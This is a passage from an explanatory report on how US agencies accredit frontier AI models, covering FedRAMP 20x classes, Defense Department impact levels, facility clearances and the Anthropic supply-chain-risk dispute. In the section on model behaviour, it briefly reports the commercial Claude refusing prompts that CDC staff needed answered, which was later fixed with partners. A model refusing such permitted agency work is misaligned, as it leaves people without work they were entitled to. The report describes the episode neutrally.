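# Security accreditation of frontier AI models and the control it gives the US government

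## What security accreditation is and who grants it

Security accreditation is an official finding that a computer system, a company or a person meets the government's security rules. US federal agencies may not run any computer system without it, whether a payroll database or a chatbot. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, therefore face accreditation as soon as they try to sell to the government.

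The approvals a lab needs to make that sale depend on the customer and the data. An analyst at the Agriculture Department who wants help with a public report can use the model once an official there accepts the risk, usually relying on an earlier check of the lab's cloud service by FedRAMP, a central programme. For military data that is sensitive but unclassified, the Defense Department (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) grades the cloud service on its own scale. If the data are secret, officials also examine the company, its owners and each employee who will handle the system. Each approval covers a company, a person or a system that contains a model, rather than the model alone.

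### The official who signs

Security accreditation rests on a duty that Congress placed on agency heads. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems, including systems that a contractor runs on its behalf. This usually covers a lab's servers when the lab hosts a model for an agency. Agencies must also test every system in their inventory at least once a year. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* section places a similar duty on the head of any agency that operates or controls a national security system, a legal category that includes classified networks.

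Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, requires agencies to carry out this duty using a method from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out seven steps. Staff prepare, categorize the system by how much harm a loss of its information would do, select security controls to match, implement them and assess whether they work. A senior official then decides whether to authorize the system, and staff monitor it afterwards. The controls come from a long NIST catalogue and mostly cover routine matters, such as how administrators manage accounts, what happens after repeated failed logins and who may connect remotely. NIST gives agencies a good deal of freedom in how they carry out each step, so two agencies can follow the same framework with quite different rigour.

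One person, the authorizing official, makes the decision. In a set of questions and answers for agencies, NIST (2021) allows a deputy to do the preparatory work but not to accept the risk, and bars the system's owner from serving as authorizing official. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the chief information officer signs the authorization.

The official reads a package containing security and privacy plans, assessment reports, and a plan for fixing the weaknesses the assessors found, and weighs these against the agency's need for the system. By signing the authorization to operate, the official accepts the system's risk, which falls well short of finding that the system is safe; NIST reminds agencies that some risk remains whatever they do. An official who badly wants a tool can therefore accept weaknesses that a colleague in another department would refuse, as long as the risk stays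 within what the agency has decided to tolerate.

An authorization comes with terms and conditions, and staff check compliance with them for as long as the system runs. It lasts for a set period or, where the agency has a strong monitoring programme, for as long as scheduled reviews go well. According to NIST, the authorizing official can rescind it if monitoring shows an unacceptable rise in risk, someone has breached federal or agency policy, or someone has broken the terms. If the official denies authorization to a system already in use, all activity on it stops. Lesser events can also lead to a new review, including a change in the supply chain, the arrival of a new authorizing official, and significant changes such as upgraded software. NIST counts a change as significant when it is likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy. Labs replace their models every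 few months, and it is unclear under that definition whether a new model is a significant change or routine maintenance.

### Where the line runs

Every authorization has an authorization boundary, which defines what it covers. NIST includes people and processes inside the boundary as well as technology. Agencies have latitude in drawing it, though the parts inside are generally under the same management. A boundary that is too wide makes the risk assessment unwieldy, while one that is too narrow leaves the agency with many small systems to manage separately.

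In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency gives its caseworkers a chat assistant built on a lab's model. The assistant runs in a host cloud, a cloud that already has government approval and through which the lab offers its model, such as Amazon's government region. The boundary contains the servers running the agency's copy of the model, the chat page, the stored questions and answers, the administrators who can log in, and the procedures they follow when they install updates. The host cloud's sign-in service and guarded buildings can be outside the boundary because they have their own approvals, and the assistant inherits their protection. The computing cluster on which the lab trained the model is also outside, as is the chatbot the lab sells to the public.

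That last exclusion matters most to a lab, because nobody assesses the training cluster against the agency's controls as long as it stays excluded. The authorizing official still has to consider supply-chain risk, and a careful one might ask how the lab guards its training runs, but that gives the official less power than an assessment would.

Some would draw a wider boundary. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP ATO for AI Platforms*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance advice, describes the boundary as including every component that handles federal information or affects its confidentiality, integrity or availability. On a broad reading, that includes the training pipeline, because someone who tampered with the model during training could corrupt the answers that caseworkers receive, which affects integrity. But an agency has no management authority over a lab's research cluster, and including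 the cluster would add thousands of machines that never handle the agency's data. How far accreditation extends into a lab depends heavily on which reading officials adopt.

### A check that agencies share

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) exists to examine cloud services once, so that the dozens of agencies buying the same services don't each have to start from scratch. FedRAMP dates its present form to a law that Congress passed at the end of 2022 and a budget-office memorandum of July 2024. It grades services in four classes, from A, the entry level, to D. Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the older Low, Moderate and High.

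FedRAMP issues a certification. Until 2026 the programme called it an authorization, which people routinely mistook for an agency's own decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that FedRAMP changed the word to end that confusion. Under the rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, an agency must still complete its own authorization to operate for any system that uses a certified service. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) also allow a provider to take a route on which an agency authorizes the service first and sends FedRAMP the signed letter, and certification follows.

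Certification does not guarantee that any agency will use a product, because each agency that wants it must still approve it. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT held a pilot Class C certification and Google's Gemini for Government held a pilot Class B.

A FedRAMP certificate gives a lab some protection from separate demands by each agency. FedRAMP forbids agencies to demand security information beyond what the programme requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The lab must also answer to FedRAMP, which can impose a corrective action plan or suspend or revoke the certificate (FedRAMP, 2026). A corrective action plan can require the lab to get approval before it makes significant changes to its service.

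### Military grades and clearances

The Defense Department sorts cloud systems by impact level, according to how sensitive their data are. Levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy requires the government to protect. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, and officials informally use "level 7" for anything higher. Civilian agencies also use the term "impact level" for their own systems, but on a different scale of low, moderate and high. According to Elevate Consult, FedRAMP adopted letters for its classes partly to stop people confusing the two scales.

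The procedure resembles the civilian one, but the demands are heavier. The Defense Information Systems Agency examines a cloud service and grants it a provisional authorization at a given level, and an official from the command that wants to use the service then signs for the system. Elevate Consult describes level 5 as the old FedRAMP High baseline with extra controls and separation of military customers from others. At levels 4 and 5, only US citizens, US nationals or other "US persons" may access the data. The firm adds that labs with engineers in several countries often discover this late. GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, handles data up to level 5, and the department counted more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

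Classified work also requires approval of the companies and people involved. A facility clearance, despite its name, is the government's finding that a company can be trusted with classified information. The government considers, among other things, whether foreign owners could direct the company or gain access to its secrets. A personnel clearance is the equivalent finding for an individual, made after a background investigation. Both require a sponsor. A government customer or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires access, and an employer must sponsor the individual. A lab without a sponsor cannot begin the process, so the government has a say before any examination starts.

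AI developers can rely on partners for part of the accreditation work. Anthropic's models reached the department's classified work through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. According to DefenseScoop, they were the only models from GenAI.mil's original partners used in classified work at the time.

| Approval | What officials examine | Who grants it | Who can withdraw it | Does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
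| Authorization to operate | System: everything inside the authorization boundary | The agency's authorizing official | The same official, or a successor | Yes, on a set date, unless continuous monitoring with scheduled reviews replaces the date |
| FedRAMP certification | System: a cloud service that many agencies may use | FedRAMP | FedRAMP | It depends on yearly independent assessment and on keeping up with the current rules; agencies should normally limit their use of Class A services to 12 months |
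| Defense Department provisional authorization at an impact level | System: a cloud service that military users may adopt | The Defense Information Systems Agency | The same agency; a command can also withdraw its own authorization to operate | It depends on continuing monitoring, and the approval can carry an end date |
| Facility clearance | Company: its owners, its leadership and its ability to protect secrets | Usually the Defense Department's security agency | The agency that granted it | No fixed date, but the company must keep a need for access and pass security reviews |
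| Personnel clearance | Person: background, conduct and foreign ties | Government adjudicators, for contractors usually in the Defense Department | The agency responsible for the clearance | Access ends with the job that needs it; continuous vetting has largely replaced periodic reinvestigation |

### Contracts and exclusions

Accreditation determines whether a system, company or person is secure enough, not whether the government will buy or on what terms. Press coverage often conflates these decisions, which is misleading because a company can have a contract while still waiting for the approval it needs to deliver. In May 2026, for example, the Defense Department announced deals in which eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorization to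 operate there or whether some were still on an expedited path to it, and the department's spokespeople did not reply.

The agreements were for "lawful operational use", which is a matter of contract law. Security controls cover how to protect a system and what it holds, while the lab and its customer negotiate which missions a model may serve. The government prefers an any-lawful-use clause, which lets it use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the lab's own usage policy prohibits it. A lab can meet every control in NIST's catalogue and still refuse that clause, and the government can then decline to buy.

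The government can also exclude suppliers, which is a separate and blunter measure. The section of the U.S. Code that makes agency heads responsible for security also requires them to comply with orders under federal procurement law that exclude a supplier or remove its products. A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal decision of this kind that bars a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. Defense Department leaders designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and the company sued.

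These actions leave a supplier with different options. When an official rescinds an authorization, the system's owner can correct the deficiencies and ask again. A contract dispute can end in new terms or a lawsuit. An excluded supplier may have nothing to correct, because the objection is to the supplier itself. The processes are also separate. Months after the Defense Department had acted against Anthropic, Will found the company among those whose products had begun FedRAMP certification.

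### What the state might shape, and how far

A lab that goes through these approvals opens its security, personnel and model versions to government influence. Security covers how the lab guards its code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would most want to copy). Personnel covers whom the lab may hire or assign to a task, and whether that depends on nationality. The government may also care which model version it runs and when the lab may replace it. Some labs already offer versions trained or configured for government users, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov.

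Influence over any of these can be slight or deep, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

The shallowest form of control is a rule that binds only the government's copy of a model. If a lab sets up separate servers for military customers and lets only US persons administer them, the rest of its engineers carry on as before. A rule on the whole company goes deeper. Rules about who owns the lab are the clearest example, because a lab can't separate its shareholders the way it can separate servers, and a facility clearance examines the company they own. Influence over what the company does for other customers goes deeper still, as when a lab delays a public release or rewrites its public usage policy because an official objected. The deepest form is ownership, where the government holds shares in the lab and can direct it as an owner would. None of the approvals in the table gives the government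 shares.

Real cases are hard to place on this scale because government influence can grow without any official ordering it. A lab may find two sets of security rules more expensive than one and apply the stricter set everywhere. A requirement that formally covered only the government's copy of a model then changes how the whole company works. Whether this counts as state control depends on what the lab would have done anyway. Outsiders rarely have good evidence of that, since a lab worried about theft has its own reasons to tighten security.

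The consequences of refusing a condition also matter. No approval in the table is compulsory for a lab that sells only to private customers, so a lab that dislikes a condition can usually refuse it and lose one sale. That is the best argument for treating accreditation as an ordinary customer's specification. The argument weakens as the government's share of a lab's revenue grows, and it weakens further if refusing a contract term can lead to an exclusion that scares off the lab's other customers. Whether accreditation works like an ordinary specification may also vary within the same lab, depending on what is being accredited. For example, nationality rules might apply only to the military servers, while a security requirement spreads to every data centre the company runs.

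## Getting a model approved for unclassified government work

A lab that wants to sell to agencies for unclassified work first has to choose between running its own service and taking it through FedRAMP, or offering the model through a host cloud, in which case officials approve the host's service. OpenAI has done both, so its case is useful for comparing the burdens of each.

### Running the service itself

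On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced FedRAMP approval at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace chatbot, and for its API platform, which lets agencies build the models into their own software. OpenAI is responsible for most of the security controls. Its engineers put the safeguards in place, collected the evidence and saw the assessment through, and agencies can read the evidence in a portal OpenAI runs. Because the company runs the service, it also decides which of its staff have access, keeps the logs and installs updates, within FedRAMP's rules.

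FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal of September 2026, explains that FedRAMP designed its new process only for services running on infrastructure it had already certified. The cloud company that provides the infrastructure is therefore responsible for the controls on buildings and hardware, while the lab is responsible for those on accounts, software and incident response. A lab that runs its models in its own data centres must use FedRAMP's older process or wait for rules that FedRAMP plans for 2027.

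The lab keeps control of the service but has to maintain a second version of it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, a help page, government requests go to a separate address. The web version offers only the chat mode, and it searches pages that OpenAI stored earlier instead of the live web. Government developers get only the latest family of models, and those who use the command-line coding tool must install one exact version. An agency that already pays for ChatGPT Enterprise cannot convert its workspace and has to move its users into a new one. These differences affect only the government's copy, so they are the shallowest form of influence described earlier.

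FedRAMP had hoped to get rid of separate government editions of commercial services. In its review of the 2025 fiscal year, FedRAMP (2025) complained that its own requirements had forced companies to build government editions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones, and that nearly every service it approved in 2023 and 2024 was such an edition. OpenAI says it wants to close the gap between its government and commercial versions. Its certified service is closer to the commercial product than ChatGPT Gov, an earlier offering that agencies install and manage in their own Microsoft cloud.

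### Offering the model through a host cloud

OpenAI's models reached the High baseline through Bedrock, the Amazon service that runs other companies' models for its customers. AI Radar's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a machine-written digest of an Amazon notice, dates the approval to 25 June 2026. The approval applies in GovCloud, the regions Amazon reserves for US persons and US-based organisations. Amazon runs the servers, the network and the sign-in system, so it is responsible for nearly all the security controls. Every agency must still sign its own authorization to operate, and the digest is wrong to say that agencies need not authorize the models themselves.

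The lab gives up most of its view of what customers do. According to AI Radar, Amazon's design stops even Amazon's staff from seeing prompts and answers while the model runs. The best evidence about the lab's side comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply-chain-risk designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about Claude Gov, which the Defense Department used through Anthropic's partners. A monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model, and its usage policy for that work is a contract term it has no technical means of enforcing. Other labs may have negotiated different terms, but a lab whose model runs on a partner's machines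 will usually know less about its users than one that runs the service itself.

Updates also pass through the host, so after a lab releases a new model to the public, government users get it only when the host has added it to its government regions. AI Radar advises customers to check which versions and features GovCloud carries, because they may lag behind the commercial ones.

In return, the lab gets approved faster. Second Front (2026), which runs an approved platform for other firms' software, announced in May that the model developer Cohere had reached High through the platform in under 90 days and without a government sponsor. Second Front benefits from reporting a short time, and it does not say how much preparation came before the 90 days. Its release also says Cohere reached High on its own terms, although Cohere inherited Second Front's controls. Even allowing for some exaggeration,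 this is much quicker than certifying a service alone. OpenAI took almost eight months from joining FedRAMP's priority list to its Moderate approval, and FedRAMP estimated that a newcomer would need two to three years under the old process.

### From controls to indicators

FedRAMP currently runs two processes. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls. The provider documents how it meets each control on a fixed list. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. These are still the usual figures, but Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* says the 2026 rules revised the lists and providers should check the current counts. According to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, the Class C list is the old Moderate list without the control on plans for fixing known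 weaknesses.

The government announced the newer process, 20x, in March 2025. It uses key security indicators, which are short statements of results that the provider must be able to demonstrate at any time. For example, a provider must be able to show that it logs and monitors every change to its service. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them under ten themes, from staff training to recovery after a failure.

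The new process is much more thorough than a comparison of its 46 indicators with Rev5's 323 controls suggests, because FedRAMP maps the indicators to related NIST controls. The indicator on logging changes maps to nine controls, and the one on giving each user and device access only to what it needs maps to about fifty. The larger difference is in the kind of evidence. Under Rev5 a provider might write a paragraph explaining how it removes the accounts of departing staff, while under 20x it would ideally have a script that checks the accounts continually and records the result.

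In June, FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which put both processes into one rulebook. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the rules took effect on 4 July for new 20x certifications and will apply to existing ones from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

### A 20x certification, step by step

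A lab starts by getting listed in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalogue of services, and choosing a class. The class determines how much FedRAMP requires the lab to prove.

| Class | Older equivalent | New FedRAMP assessment before applying | Automated checks for each indicator | Record of past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Optional, if the provider passed another accepted audit in the past 12 months | Optional | Optional |
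| B | Low | Required | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two | Six months |
| D | High | Required | At least four | 18 months |

Class A is an entry route for companies that already have a commercial audit, such as the SOC 2 Type II report that many software firms commission for their corporate customers. These companies must address only seven of the indicators. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving up to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026).

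Class C calls for a six-month record, but a service that has not been running that long can still qualify if it has the measuring tools in place and commits to using them. A lab whose government version is new may qualify this way.

Next the lab hires an independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP. In the trial version of the process, described in FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, the assessor analyses and validates what the provider has presented and attests to its quality. FedRAMP then judges the provider's security from those materials. Under the 2026 rules, the assessment must be no more than three months old when the lab applies. An older one can be updated by reviewing what has changed, unless it is more than nine months old.

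The lab then submits a package that describes the service, uses the results of the checks to show how the lab meets each requirement, and includes a real or sample copy of the report that agencies will receive later. The lab must have verified the contents within the previous seven days and must supply much of the information in a machine-readable format. It must also apply in its own name. FedRAMP used to let assessors submit applications for their clients, but this left it unclear who was responsible for errors. The lab is now responsible even for material that an outside firm prepared. FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days of receiving the package.

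Under the old process, a company new to FedRAMP usually had to find an agency willing to sponsor it, which gave individual agencies an informal veto over who could enter the market. *AI in action* (2025), from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, which houses FedRAMP, lists the removal of this requirement for AI providers among GSA's achievements. A lab no longer has to please a particular customer before an assessment, though it still needs a customer afterwards.

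After certification, the lab must keep producing evidence. It publishes periodic reports for agencies and announces the date of the next one. It must also maintain an inbox for urgent FedRAMP messages, which FedRAMP tests every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the deadline for reporting some security incidents is now as short as 15 minutes. In July 2026, FedRAMP also began marking corrective action plans on a service's public page and showing the service's certification history. This puts more pressure on a lab than a private reprimand would, because competitors' sales staff will see it.

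### The timetable and what became of it

On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP began giving priority to AI chatbots for everyday use by federal workers, six days after the council of agency chief information officers urged it to do so (GSA, 2025). Under FedRAMP (2025), a service needed central sign-on, access by role and usage analytics to qualify. It had to keep any model information learned from an agency's data inside that agency's environment unless the agency agreed otherwise. It also needed either proven demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council. Finally, it had to be on GSA's purchasing schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

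Those conditions cover product design as well as security. FedRAMP did not have to order labs to adopt them, because it offered faster approval in return and any lab could decline and wait its turn. Large corporate customers ask for most of the same features, though, so the conditions were probably a small burden for a company like OpenAI.

FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the list on 2 September 2025, with completion at the Low level planned for early November. The targets set that year were ambitious, and most were not met on time.

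| Milestone | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise certified at 20x Low | Early November 2025 | At the end of December GSA was still waiting for the first AI-priority approvals; OpenAI announced Moderate on 27 April 2026 |
| First three AI-priority approvals at Low | January 2026 | Gemini for Government certified on 21 January |
| Moderate pilot finished | October to December 2025 | First Moderate approvals on 6 March 2026 |
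| Low and Moderate open to all providers | January to March 2026 | Applications opened on 31 August 2026; Will reported the first full Class C, for Perplexity, on 3 November |
| High pilot opened | July to September 2026 | Application window set for 1 to 4 December 2026 |

The date for Google comes from FedRAMP's Marketplace listing, *Gemini for Government*, and the March date comes from Knox Systems. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 explains some of the early delay, but not why the general opening came about five months late, although FedRAMP had warned in its 2025 review that it was short of staff and would change its schedules as it learned.

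Will also reports that Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, was the first company to reach Class C under the final rules. OpenAI and Google hold only pilot certificates, which FedRAMP has labelled as such since 21 October so that buyers can tell them apart. FedRAMP gave Will's publication no more detail about use than it gave on its blog. It believes agencies use the pilot products widely but lacks the data to show it.

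### How models reach High

On 3 November, no service had a 20x certification at Class D. Elevate Consult says a provider that wants its own High certificate must for now take the Rev5 route with an agency sponsor. A lab can avoid the long list of controls and the search for a sponsor by putting its model on a platform already certified at High, as OpenAI did with Amazon and Cohere did with Second Front. The host has already met the baseline for its servers, staff and procedures, so the remaining review mostly covers the addition of the model.

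FedRAMP plans to add a 20x option for Class D. Its September proposal limits the pilot to ten participants, all of whom must hold a full Class C certificate before 1 December 2026. ChatGPT's pilot certificate does not meet this requirement. Final packages are due on 17 March 2027, which would leave FedRAMP about three months to publish working rules before it stops taking new Rev5 applications. If the pilot runs as late as the earlier stages did, labs without a host could temporarily have no route to High.

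The proposed Class D requirements are heavier than those for the other classes. A Class D service would have to run on Class D infrastructure, use only outside components that have at least a Class B certificate, and provide engineers to help agencies review its evidence. New indicators would also address foreign ownership, control or influence, which has so far mattered mainly for classified work. If FedRAMP adopts the proposal, investors' nationality could become an issue for a lab that sells only unclassified services. According to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open*, a summary by the vendor Lazarus Alliance, the detailed requirements were still proposals after public comment closed on 19 November.

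FedRAMP expects few commercial companies to make the full investment in Class D. If that is right, host clouds will remain the normal way to reach High, and the large cloud companies will have considerable influence over which models agencies can use with their most sensitive unclassified data.

### Levels 4 and 5 and GenAI.mil

The Defense Department requires services at impact levels 4 and 5 to keep their data on infrastructure in the United States, in addition to meeting the rules on nationality and the separation of military customers described earlier. Amazon meets these requirements with GovCloud, whose regions are physically and logically separate from the rest of its cloud. A lab doing this alone would need a second set of servers and a restricted group of people to run them, which is a large part of why labs turn to hosts for military work.

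The same difference helps explain a puzzling statement in the Anthropic case. The court found that GSA and the Defense Department granted Claude authorization for High and for levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, but FedRAMP certifies services, and the court named none in that passage. The service was very probably not Anthropic's own, because seventeen months later Will found Anthropic's products only at the start of FedRAMP's process, and the Defense Department was already using Claude Gov through partner platforms. The approvals most likely belonged to a host cloud. The best guess is Amazon Bedrock, which obtained the same set for OpenAI's models a year later. If so, the host held the certificate that the court attributed to the model, and Anthropic could offer Claude at those levels only while a host carried it.

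GenAI.mil, a large-scale example of these approvals, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both with level 5 approval, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. By then more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million people had used the platform at least once. Growth had slowed, since the total had already passed 1.3 million after five months. These totals include people who tried it only once, so they are weak evidence of how many use it for their daily work.

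A FedRAMP class is also a poor guide to military approval, as Gemini shows. Google's Marketplace listing is for Class B (formerly Low) and dates from January 2026, weeks after soldiers had started using Gemini at level 5. The military approval must therefore rest on something else, presumably the separate approvals Google holds for its government cloud. Buyers who compare labs by FedRAMP class alone will misjudge what each can handle.

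Security approval did not guarantee a model a place on GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed adding Claude, which already had level 5 approval, to the platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause. It could demand this because it owned the platform. Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

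### The model's behaviour

Assessors examine the system around the model. None of the 46 indicators covers whether the model's answers are accurate, how often it refuses reasonable requests, whether a user can talk it past its safeguards, or how it behaves when it acts on its own. Among those that come close, one requires providers to test changes automatically as they deploy them, and another requires them to use cryptography to confirm that their machine-based resources are intact. An assessor could use the second to check that the model weights on a government server match those the lab released. That would rule out tampering after release, but it would not detect bad behavior the model already had.

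In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts that agency staff needed answered. A security assessment would not have found this problem, because the refusals were not a security flaw. A public health agency asking about dangerous pathogens will naturally run into safeguards that Anthropic designed for the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

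Agencies can test how models behave on USAi, a shared platform that GSA opened in August 2025 so they could try models before buying, but results there don't affect a FedRAMP certificate. This separation usefully protects labs, because FedRAMP can make a lab change how it logs its engineers' access, but changes to what the model will say have to be negotiated with customers.

### Does the faster process check less?

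The main argument for 20x is that the old process was too slow. When the 2025 fiscal year began, nearly 90 services were waiting for a final decision, FedRAMP planned to finish 50, and decisions were taking more than a year. It had approved only about 350 services in 13 years. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that even changes to approved services took four to 12 months to clear. A lab that replaces its models several times a year would never have caught up, and its government customers would have been using software that the lab had stopped improving. Another argument is that automated checks improve security. A document describing an account policy can be out of date within weeks, whereas an automated check shows whether the policy works today. OpenAI says the 20x process did not force it to choose between speed and rigour, but a company that has just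 passed has reason to praise the process.

The objection to faster approval is that it leaves fewer people looking at the evidence, and FedRAMP's own account partly supports this. To clear the backlog, FedRAMP's board agreed that final reviewers should make sure agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, and should stop trying to remove all risk. This moves work to the agencies, although FedRAMP had blamed earlier delays on their overburdened security teams. In 2024 the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, reported that several agencies sponsored no services at all and relied on other departments' work. FedRAMP itself began the 2026 fiscal year with nearly ten full-time posts empty and a hiring freeze in force.

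The evidence also comes from the company under review. Under 20x, the provider designs the automated checks and hires the assessor who validates their results. A check can pass every day while measuring the wrong thing. Rev5 had similar weaknesses, because providers wrote their own descriptions and hired their own assessors, so this is a better reason to want skilled assessors than to return to it.

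The objection is stronger for Class B than for Class C. The Class B rules only recommend automation, so a provider might supply neither the old narrative nor much live data. Class C requires two automated checks for every indicator, and it looks much better in comparison with Moderate. FedRAMP expects Class D to give more assurance than the old High, but nobody can test that until the pilot produces its first certificates. There is also no public comparison of security incidents under the two processes for the certified AI services, and the first full Class C certificate is too recent to provide one.

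## Clearing the company and its owners

The approvals for unclassified work mostly concern the service that hosts the model. For secret and top-secret work, officials also examine the company, its owners and the people who run it. A lab must hold a facility clearance before any of its employees can see classified information.

The rules for clearing a company are in 32 CFR Part 117, and they apply to shipyards and software firms alike. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the process for the Defense Department and for other agencies that have agreements with the department. The Energy Department keeps authority over nuclear secrets, and the Director of National Intelligence keeps authority over intelligence sources and methods.

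### Who needs a clearance

A lab's sponsor can start the clearance process as early as the bidding stage if bidders need access to classified information, according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The lab must exist under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of honest dealing and employ enough cleared staff to follow the rules. The government must also judge that the lab does not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests". That condition is open-ended, so officials could use it to refuse a company that meets all the others.

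Three officials at the lab need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's clearance. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility's operations, so at a lab this is likely to be the chief executive or someone close to that rank. This official cannot delegate accountability for the facility. The facility security officer supervises the security measures, and a third official runs the programme against insider threats. All three must be US citizens except in exceptional circumstances, and one person may hold more than one of the posts.

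DCSA also reviews anyone else who can influence the company's management, including directors and majority shareholders. It can require them to obtain clearances or let the company exclude them from classified information. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the director will have no access to classified information and cannot adversely affect the company's classified work. This lets a lab keep a foreign director, or an American one who does not want a background investigation. Exclusion is harder to use for a founder who controls most of the votes, because the board would have to state that the founder has no harmful influence over classified contracts.

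### Inspections and the duty to report

A cleared lab must run an insider-threat programme, which collects and reports signs that an employee might steal or leak secrets. When the government investigates someone, the lab must supply relevant security, cybersecurity and personnel records on request, and arrange private interviews with employees. The lab must also inspect its own security at least once a year, and the senior management official must certify the inspection in writing.

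DCSA carries out its own reviews, and a lab that refuses one cannot keep its clearance. The agency usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced, and the rule allows it to examine employees and "all areas and receptacles" under the company's control. Read literally, this would cover offices and data centres where nobody does classified work. But reviews are meant to check that the company protects classified information, so DCSA would have little reason to examine a commercial training cluster unless it suspected that secrets had reached it. Similarly, Defense Department staff can ask for equipment to analyse after a cyberattack, but the lab has to provide it only to help them find out whether attackers took the department's information.

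The lab must also report changes that might affect its clearance, such as a new director, a change of ownership or an approaching bankruptcy. It must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, including those that do no classified work.

When a lab enters talks that could reasonably lead to effective foreign ownership or control, it must report the details in writing. If the talks are about a merger or takeover, it must also submit a plan for limiting the foreign buyer's influence. An ordinary minority investment would not normally require such a report, but the lab would have to update its disclosure form if the investment materially changed its answers.

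### Anthropic's 18 months

The best-documented clearance of a frontier lab is Anthropic's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that DCSA granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month vetting process. The court's order doesn't date the grant but places it before the government moved against Anthropic at the end of February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024.

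When DCSA granted the clearance, Anthropic's usage policy for Defense Department work already contained the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance that the company later refused to drop. The court treated this as evidence that the department had not regarded the restrictions as a security risk. That inference is reasonable, but the clearance is limited evidence for it. The listed conditions for a clearance don't mention what a company lets customers do with its product, so DCSA may never have considered the usage policy. It could have raised the policy under the open-ended condition on national security risk, but evidently did not think it serious enough to refuse the clearance. The clearance did not prevent the department from later designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

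Anthropic probably avoided some of the 18-month wait by working through partners, since defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024 and the Defense Department had Claude Gov from March 2025.

### The foreign-ownership test

A company cannot get a facility clearance while it is under unmitigated foreign ownership, control or influence, except in rare cases. A company is under such control or influence if a foreign interest could direct it in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. According to DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, that power can be indirect, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

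DCSA weighs the size of the foreign shareholding together with how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, the company's record of following US law, and any history of espionage against US targets. Because it weighs these factors together and no percentage of shares is decisive, DCSA has considerable discretion. Two labs with equal foreign shareholdings could get different decisions if their investors come from different countries.

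The company starts by completing Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The May 2025 edition has nine questions and gives an average completion time of 100 minutes, though a lab with complicated finances would probably need longer. A knowingly false answer is a federal crime. GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision from February 2026, so companies should check the current thresholds before filing.

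Larkfield AI is an invented lab that serves as an example for the questions. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund owns 6% of it and has no right to appoint a director. One of the seven directors is a Canadian citizen with no connection to the fund. Larkfield sells its chatbot worldwide, runs a research subsidiary in London and has borrowed money to buy servers.

| Question | What the company must disclose | Larkfield's answer |
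|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any foreign holding of 5% or more of a class of shares | Yes, the fund's 6% |
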